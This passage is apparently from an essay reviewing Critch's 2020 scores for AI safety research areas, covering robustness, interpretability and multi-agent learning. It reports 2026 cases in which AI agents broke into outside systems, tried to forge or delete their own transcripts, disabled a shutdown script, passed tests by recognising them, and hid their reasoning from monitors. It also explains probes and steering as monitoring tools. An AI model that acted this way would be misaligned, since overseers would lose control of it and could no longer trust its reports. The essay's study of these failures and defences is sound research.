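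On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a contractor mistakenly connected the models to the internet. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally gave it internet access. Both sets of tests ran with the models' cybersecurity safeguards deliberately switched off. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

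These cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into such behaviour. Most involved internal systems or tests with some protection removed, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Rare failures are still important at that scale. Critch's calculation allowed a failure rate of about six in ten million, which gives a 55% chance of no failures in a million operations. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about 600 failures, and keeping the 55% chance would require a rate of about six in ten billion. The comparison is rough because most of those runs could never have hurt anybody, but the number of operations is growing faster than Critch assumed when he chose a million as a modest example.

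### Does a score of 1 still make sense?

Interpolating linearly between Critch's scores, neglect should fall from 3 in 2020 to a little below 2 by the end of 2026. That forecast holds up well for competence, since systems that can carry out research or navigate unfamiliar computer networks are at least as adaptable as he expected. But it looks wrong for keeping capable agents within their limits. His score measures progress against need, and the need grew enormously once companies gave models tools and let them act, so a neglect score above 3 would be easy to defend.

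This part of the problem fits his own definition of robustness, which covered any risk from a change of context. It also fits his main reason for studying the field, which was to learn whether safe behaviour in a controlled setting would last outside it. He might still answer that it belongs to alignment, or to side-effect minimisation, which he scored at 4.

Christiano had pressed Critch on this point in a reply. He described the basic aim of robustness research as making sure a system keeps some property in use when developers can check for it only during training. Critch's low score suggested to him that Critch either thought this was the easy part or thought the field was making no real progress on it. Christiano said many people had the opposite intuition, that much of the harm would come from behaviour anyone would have recognised as bad if it had appeared in training. The incidents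 of 2026 fit that description, since people at OpenAI did not need a theory of society to see that breaking into a health agency's computers was wrong.

These failures also count against the idea that commercial incentives would be enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid them. Shah's argument that developers would need robustness research to meet public demands still looks right. The best evidence that extra work can help comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that a small set of well-written conversations did more than thousands of direct examples. Anthropic learned this only after it had built a model family with the problem. However, a company did pay for the work, as Critch predicted.

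His best reply is that companies launch a system once it reaches a fixed threshold of reliability, so better methods only bring the launch forward. If that threshold is low, we should expect failures to persist. Anthropic's own account gives him some support, since its checks had found the blackmail problem while Claude 4 was still in training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones. A company that considers its models good enough for now has little commercial reason to delay a launch.

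The reply doesn't cover everything that happened, however. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests that Claude 4 models had failed, so the reliability of Anthropic's released models did not stay fixed. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of the company's internal research, before any decision to launch, so better training could have prevented the breach even without improving any product. Critch could say that companies would then trust their internal agents with more work sooner, but he would need evidence for that, and a score of 1 leaves almost no room for being wrong about it.

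Hendrycks rated robustness much higher soon after the 2020 ranking. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, made it one of the main research areas. *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), which he wrote with a co-author, gave detecting unfamiliar inputs the same top mark for importance as resisting deliberate attack. Hendrycks expected future AI systems to pursue goals that other AI systems had learned from people. A powerful system will find and exploit any weak points in such a goal, so the learned version of human values has to withstand those attempts. OpenAI's flattering chatbot was a mild case of a system exploiting a flawed learned goal. Hendrycks also wanted detectors that could warn people about a dangerous system early enough to stop it.

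Hendrycks put systems that pursue the wrong goals under alignment and used "robustness" for threats from outside the model. He and Critch disagreed about how much ordinary progress would improve robustness. Hendrycks thought that making models more capable barely helped against deliberate attack, and he pointed out that training image models to resist it made them much less accurate on normal pictures. That kind of robustness makes a company's product worse, so the incentives Critch was counting on discourage it.

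## Interpretability: did it deserve the joint highest score?

Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, tied with accountability, and forecast that its neglect score would fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030. He expected that interpretability would lead developers to misjudge their own systems less often, and that it would let other people hold companies responsible for the principles their systems follow, perhaps before those systems did much harm. He also expected it to let rival companies and countries see enough of one another's AI to cooperate and agree on treaties, which he thought might turn out to be its most important use.

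The first benefit has partly arrived, because researchers have used interpretability to find problems that ordinary tests missed. The second has barely begun, since only the companies can look inside their best models. There is no well-known example of the third. On this record, an 8 is hard to justify, and most of the case for it still depends on what the field might do later.

### Readable models and reverse-engineered ones

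Most of the research Critch praised was not the kind that later became popular. Cynthia Rudin, whose strict definition of interpretability he favoured, co-wrote four of the seven papers he listed as valuable. In one, researchers predicted strokes from a short list of if-then rules that a doctor could follow from top to bottom. Two of the other papers were about what "interpretable" should mean. Only *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and six co-authors, was about looking inside an ordinary neural network after training.

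Olah's approach grew into mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an introduction for general readers, describes language models as "grown, not built". Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody chooses what each one does. Someone with the model can look up every number and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

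Rudin's approach would avoid the problem by starting with a simpler model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reported some progress on models designed to be readable, but no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. So most of the evidence about Critch's score comes from a kind of research that he listed once. That research also doesn't meet Rudin's definition, because understanding these networks takes so much extra engineering.

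### More concepts than neurons

Each neuron in a network receives numbers from other neurons, combines them and passes on one number, its activation. Early researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron. They used the word *feature* for a meaningful unit and *circuit* for a group of connected features that does a job. For example, a car detector might combine a detector for windows in the upper part of a picture with one for wheels in the lower part.

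Some neurons responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own pattern of activation across several neurons, called a direction, and each neuron takes part in several patterns.

Suppose a network has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: cats, cars and tax. Training could settle on three directions spread evenly around a circle:

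cats = (1, 0)

cars = (−0.5, 0.87)

tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2. If several concepts are present, their activations add up. To read off a concept, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, add the results, and set a negative total to zero.

| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for cats | Reading for cars | Reading for tax |
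|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cats and cars | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone is read correctly. Two that appear together each look half as strong as they should, and all three together cancel out. This arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 3% of inputs contain at least one of them but only 0.03% contain two or more. The reading is therefore correct for about 99% of inputs that contain any of the concepts. But a researcher can't give neuron 1 a simple name, because it rises for cats and falls for both cars and tax.

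### Taking activations apart

If concepts really are in superposition, researchers have to untangle them before they can study them. From 2023 their favourite tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

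f = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b and c to make the loss as small as possible. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part adds a penalty for each feature in use, scaled by the constant λ, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each set of activations from few features. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

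That penalty distorts the results even in the two-neuron example. Suppose only cats are present and the autoencoder has found the right direction for them. If it outputs a strength of s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest when s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the strength is 0.9 instead of 1. A lower λ reduces this error, but the autoencoder can then use more features in its explanation, which makes the explanation harder to read.

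Anthropic (2025) moved from features to circuits with a method called circuit tracing, published in March. Researchers replace part of the language model with an approximation made of readable features. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. When they asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. They checked this by replacing the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

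Probes are much simpler. A researcher collects activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers, and fits one weight for each activation:

probability of dishonesty = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = w · x + b

A probe runs on activations the model has already computed to produce its answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. But it can detect only what somebody has collected examples of, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the detected information.

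Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations is involved in a behaviour by *steering*. They record the activations for two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set from the other to get the direction, then add or remove it while the model is running. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction is probably involved in that behaviour.

### From complete explanations to useful ones

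Interpretability was a small field when Critch scored it. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers now work on reverse-engineering neural networks. Interpretability has also attracted investment. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million, some of it from Anthropic.

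In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, and set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI would arrive before such a tool was ready.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on complete explanations as its main goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, which it later thought was the wrong measure. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would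 handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model.

Researchers studying circuits also couldn't easily tell what one part of a network did by switching it off, because other parts often compensate. And models had begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, so researchers had far more to explain than a single answer.

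The team started from safety problems, chose a measurable task for each one, and tried the easiest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned while solving mathematics problems that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it plainly that shutdown did, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

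Sparse autoencoders are still useful when researchers don't know what to look for. The team credited them with finding features that indicate whether a model knows about a person or thing, and OpenAI used them to find the "misaligned persona" features in models trained on insecure code. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described them as a valuable tool.

Google DeepMind's change of direction had critics. In the discussion of the post, one alignment researcher argued that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Darwin predicting the effects of his theory before he had thought of it. The researcher also felt that much of the field had given up on solving the whole problem. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from partial improvements. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity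 had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger.

Hendrycks thought the team had been too slow to change. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 because he doubted the mechanistic approach, and he considered its disappointing results entirely foreseeable. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but expected too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it. That seems a fair reason for one more researcher to do practical work, though it would be a bad reason for every researcher to do so.

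A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed answers sooner. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the written reasoning had been enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it may be less useful with later models.

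### Were single neurons readable all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had abandoned single neurons for a bad reason. He had helped create the theory he was attacking. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they presented it as the original example of superposition. He now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

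Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in the old image network on faults in its design and on weak tools. He retrained it with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and training data. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, whereas he had originally found almost none that were.

He also examined Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations. In an earlier OpenAI project that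 he started, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure, so different tools, models and definitions can give very different answers.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made better measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than distinguishing them from closely related passages.

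Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came from work for an Anthropic research programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

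Being able to name the neurons doesn't make a whole model easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has roughly 35 times as many in total. A full explanation of one step therefore gets much longer as models grow, even if every line is readable.

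The neurons do have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that using them to steer a model works about as well as trained methods and requires no training. As detectors of harmful text, they beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the return to neurons looks more like an easier way to do what researchers could already do than a route to Amodei's scan.

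### Do developers misjudge their systems less?

The best evidence for Critch's first benefit comes from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of prompts to find a direction for the model's belief that it was being tested, then subtracted that direction from its activations. With less awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

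Anyone who had trusted the original tests would have badly misjudged the model, since the difference between 0% and 8% is about eighty failures in a thousand tests of the same kind. Neither number is the true rate in everyday use. The correction was only partial, and changing a model's activations can have side effects that look like hidden misbehaviour. The audit also benefited little from years of work on circuits, since sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering direction. Anthropic learned something important about the model but still released it.

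Researchers can now search for such thoughts without deciding in advance which ones to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The second copy receives only the description, so a good description has to contain most of the information in the activations.

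Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate exercise, researchers trained a model to misbehave and asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with it. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even with no access to the training data.

A fluent description can still be wrong, because training rewards the reconstruction and doesn't directly reward honesty or clarity. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to confirm their findings from the audit.

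Companies have also begun to use interpretability outside audits. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own internal agents, followed by an AI reviewer, automated investigation and human response. Some of Anthropic's monitors for its live systems are based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey wrote that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is well short of Amodei's goal for 2027.

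No one can say how many bad judgements these methods have prevented, because companies choose which audits to describe, but the Sonnet 4.5 case shows that they have prevented at least one. It also supports Critch's claim that developers who can see more of what a system is doing will be harder to fool, which was the part of his argument that his critics disputed least.

### Can outsiders hold a company to account?

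In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. This was a good opportunity to use interpretability, if it makes outside investigations easier.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on the agents' message board. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Yet the agents had looked for ways to forge or delete their transcripts, and METR found small forgeries in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Examining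 the model's activations might have provided a check on that evidence.

It might also have told them little, since most existing methods struggle with long tasks and complicated surroundings. The agents' written reasoning would have been enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring system it now uses to read such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The failure was mainly that this system, which already worked, wasn't running at the time.

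Anthropic has used interpretability to explain its own incidents. Lindsey described investigations that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and said one of their purposes was public communication. The results can make a company's explanation more informative, but outsiders still have to trust the company because it owns the model, runs the investigation and decides what to publish.

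Outside researchers can do much more with open models. Some developers use "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models treated this way and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is close to what Critch had in mind, since a regulator or customer could use such a result to challenge a developer's safety claim before anyone was harmed.

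The companies with the most capable models don't release them in this form. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with unpublished designs. Better methods alone won't give outsiders access, and whether regulators should require it is a legal matter. So far, interpretability has helped companies explain themselves more than it has helped anyone else catch their false claims.

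### Could rivals inspect one another?

The game theory behind Critch's third benefit includes work by Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern on "translucent" players, who may give away what they are about to do. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit their military AI. Each gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 point if both break it. A country that breaks it alone gets 5 points, and its rival gets nothing.

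If the countries can't observe each other, each does better by cheating. Now suppose there is a chance p that the other country sees the cheating coming and abandons the agreement too. The expected value of cheating is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 points if the other country also keeps it. Cheating is worth less than that on average once p, the chance of detection, is above one half. A cheat can expect 3.8 points at a 30% chance of detection, but only 2.2 at 70%. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be perfect, which makes Critch's hope more reasonable than it sounds. However, if undetected cheating brought 21 points instead of 5, p would have to be above 90%.

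Interpretability could raise p only if the inspectors were looking at the right system. A country might show them a harmless model and run another one elsewhere. The inspectors would also need the model's activations, and a rival that collected enough of them might learn to copy the model. Researchers would have to solve both problems with secure hardware or trusted intermediaries, and finding more features wouldn't help with either.

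No rival companies or governments are publicly known to have used interpretability to check on each other. Six years is a short time for a treaty, so this doesn't refute a prediction about what might eventually happen. But Critch thought this use might matter most, and it must account for a good part of the 8. Current tools are unlikely to persuade a suspicious government, because their own inventors don't trust them as a primary defence.

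### Has the field mainly sped up products?

Critch also expected interpretability to speed up product development, and to become "a crucial bottleneck" for many companies. That hasn't happened. Companies have made their models much more capable without understanding how they work, largely by training them on more data and on problems whose answers a computer can check. When a product misbehaves, better data or further training will often fix it, as the Google DeepMind team acknowledged.

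Some investors still see a business in interpretability. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, based on an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, presents it as a way to edit models directly and warns that ordinary training can have unexpected results. Developers would certainly pay for a reliable way to remove an unwanted behavior without damaging anything else. But such a method would also make models safer, so it would be hard to count only its commercial value.

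A less direct effect seems more likely, in which interpretability makes companies more willing to use and launch AI systems. OpenAI uses probes to monitor agents that work inside the company, and managers who trust this monitoring will probably give the agents more to do. An audit can likewise reassure a company that is deciding whether to launch. Critch used this mechanism to justify a 1 for robustness, and extended it to interpretability in his 2024 warning about misuse. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The tools are still too weak to be relied on alone, so they have done only limited good and probably haven't brought many launches forward.

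Critch's forecast for neglect is easier to assess. A straight line between his scores gives about 3.6 at the end of 2026. Researchers have made much progress since 2020, when they were mostly studying image networks. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring models could get worse as AI develops. If models write down less of their reasoning, people will need to read more of it from the activations, and the need for interpretability will grow just as companies start to depend on it. A neglect score of 5 is easier to defend than 3.6. Researchers would have to make their tools reliable enough to catch a model that hides what it is doing to bring the score down to 2 by 2030.

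## Multi-agent learning: was the danger foreseen and the field misjudged?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment. Critch gave it 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to run "fleets of rapidly interacting machines" that might endanger society. He forecast that its neglect score would fall from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030.

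He still thought the subject was important. In the same passage he wrote that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complicated behaviour of many interacting systems, and from people underestimating it. He recommended 14 papers from the field, all for their educational value. He also made an exception for research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their tasks put them in competition. Rival companies and countries will probably train their agents separately, and cooperation between those agents could prevent conflicts that hurt bystanders. But he warned that machines that cooperate well might shut people out and eventually replace them.

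Critch was right that groups of agents would misbehave in ways that tests of single agents miss. But these groups consist mostly of language models that could already work together, and multi-agent reinforcement learning made little visible contribution to them. That counts against both his forecast of the field's neglect and his reason for scoring it low on helpfulness.

### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

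The standard example of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, one of Critch's 14 papers, used these rewards:

| Your choice | Your reward if the other cooperates | Your reward if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 |
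| Defect | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q and nothing you do can change q. Your expected rewards are:

cooperating: q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (−3) = 2q − 3

defecting: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 2q − 2

Defecting is better by 1 point whatever q is. An agent that learns alone treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings, so it gradually learns to defect. The other agent does the same, and each gets −2 a round instead of the −1 it would get if both cooperated.

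Playing repeatedly should help, because each agent can respond to what the other did. A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the experiments, each round counted 4% less than the one before. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets −1 in every round, for a total of −1 / (1 − 0.96) = −25. An agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, for a total of −48. Cooperating therefore scores higher against tit-for-tat, but agents that start with random strategies seldom discover tit-for-tat. Much of the benefit of rewarding cooperation comes from teaching the other agent to cooperate, which an agent that learns alone ignores.

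Foerster and colleagues added it to the calculation. In their version of the game, a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' strategies, and V₁ the first agent's expected total reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). An agent with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) adjusts θ₁ to increase:

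V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change the second agent will make in its next learning step. It depends on θ₁ because the first agent's behaviour helps determine the rewards the second agent learns from. The first agent can therefore act in ways that steer the second towards cooperation.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The share of agents playing tit-for-tat rose from 20.8% to 81.0%. A further experiment also paired an ordinary learner with a LOLA agent:

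| Pair | Ordinary learner, reward per round | LOLA agent, reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 each | |
| One of each | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| Two LOLA agents | | −1.04 each |

A selfish designer would choose LOLA in either case. Against an ordinary learner, switching to it improves the reward from −1.99 to −1.28, and against a LOLA agent from −1.54 to −1.04. Critch made his exception with this kind of result in mind, since nobody has to make the agents generous. But pairing a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner also illustrates his worry. The LOLA agent does better than its partner because it can influence what the partner learns, and an agent could use the same ability to exploit others.

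The method worked less well in a game closer to real life. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but if an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took every coin they could, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour instead of reading them directly. If both agents collect the same number of coins, and a share p of them match the collector's colour, each agent gains an average of 1 − 2(1 − p) points per coin. That is 0.6 points at 80% but only 0.2 at 60%, so two-thirds of the benefit of cooperating disappears.

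LOLA assumes that each agent can read the other's internal settings, which competing companies are unlikely to allow. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) called the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. Researchers proposed several fixes, but *LOQA* (2024) still used the same table of prisoner's dilemma rewards as the original paper seven years earlier.

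### A programme for cooperation

Less than four weeks after Critch posted his scores, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which argued for much more work on cooperation. Most of them worked at DeepMind. They complained that AI researchers had concentrated on games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Roughly 10% to 15% of the citations of multi-agent research in machine learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet in most real situations, people have some interests in common. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may be happy to let another car cross the lane, but only if it won't stop there.

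Researchers wanted AI systems to get better at understanding others, communicating, making believable commitments and building institutions. They suggested testing these skills in games where players have to cooperate. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen. Diplomacy is harder because players need allies who may later betray them.

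Dafoe and colleagues took Critch's worry about exclusion seriously. Criminals cooperate, companies can fix prices together, and an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. But they proposed that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit society overall. They expected improvements in coercion to partly cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while improvements in cooperation would add up. They also argued that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, predatory ones throughout evolution and history.

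The proposal depends heavily on the words "widely shared". Critch worried that machines would become better at cooperation than people, and history offers little reassurance to those outside the successful group. But the two positions are closer than his score of 2 suggests. Critch was scoring what the field would probably produce without a change in direction, whereas Dafoe and colleagues wanted to change what it produced, and their programme greatly expands the exception he had made.

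The programme soon gained institutional support. GovAI, the Oxford research centre that Dafoe directed, co-organised a workshop on cooperative AI at a leading machine learning conference in December 2020. In May 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its launch with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit. Foerster became one of its advisers. The foundation says it favours "differential progress", meaning research that improves cooperation more than it improves deception or threats. One of its grants went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, for work on measuring how good AI systems are at coercion.

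The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), was written by more than forty researchers and divided failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two delivery robots from one company that block each other in a corridor. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate although they could all gain from it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, like pricing systems that are supposed to compete. A training method that reduces conflict could therefore increase collusion.

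Hammond and colleagues called these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They said this was because groups of advanced agents were still rare and nobody had solved the simpler problem of making a single agent safe. Developers still tested their systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact.

### Groups of language models

In 2020 researchers expected agents to learn to interact by playing against or alongside each other, often for millions of rounds. Language models instead learn from human text how people negotiate and delegate, so a company can give several copies of one model a shared folder, tell them to divide up a job, and have a working team without training them together.

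Public evidence suggests that multi-agent reinforcement learning has had little influence on the best models, though companies publish little about how they train their agents, and some may use it without saying so. Hammond and colleagues wrote that methods in which agents learn to reward one another's cooperation still had to be scaled up to those models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) distinguishes the older experiments, which studied behaviour that agents had learned in a simulated environment, from newer ones on language models.

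The field contributed more to the design of tests. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether groups of language models could share a resource, using several measurements from an earlier study of reinforcement learning agents that shared one.

### Sharing a lake

In the main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills completely. If each tries to take 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they try to catch, so they empty it. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk before the next month.

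Piatti and colleagues ran this scenario and two similar ones, about grazing and pollution, for up to 12 simulated months. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never kept the resource going for the full period. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going in 53.3% of runs. Agents overused the resource 21% less when they could talk, and most of what they said was negotiation. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

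These failures came partly from poor foresight, since many models seemed unable to work out how their catches would affect the lake. But better reasoning may not be enough to prevent them. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave newer models a stricter version in which each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. Some groups could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced any law that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75.0% with it. With only 40 runs of each kind, that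 difference could be due to chance after correcting for Rehm's other comparisons.

Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake eventually produced only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one in 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none without laws did. Agents often proposed removing a member, which would have saved the others, but nearly always voted the proposal down. When Rehm gave each group a reserve of 100 units to share out, 27.5% of groups avoided starvation, and nearly all of those kept all five members.

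The result is more useful as a warning against judging a model's cooperativeness from one game than as evidence that the agents are uncooperative. The agents refused to expel one another, but many people would refuse too. The same models behaved quite differently when Rehm changed the amount of fish or the savings they started with.

### Cheating that spreads

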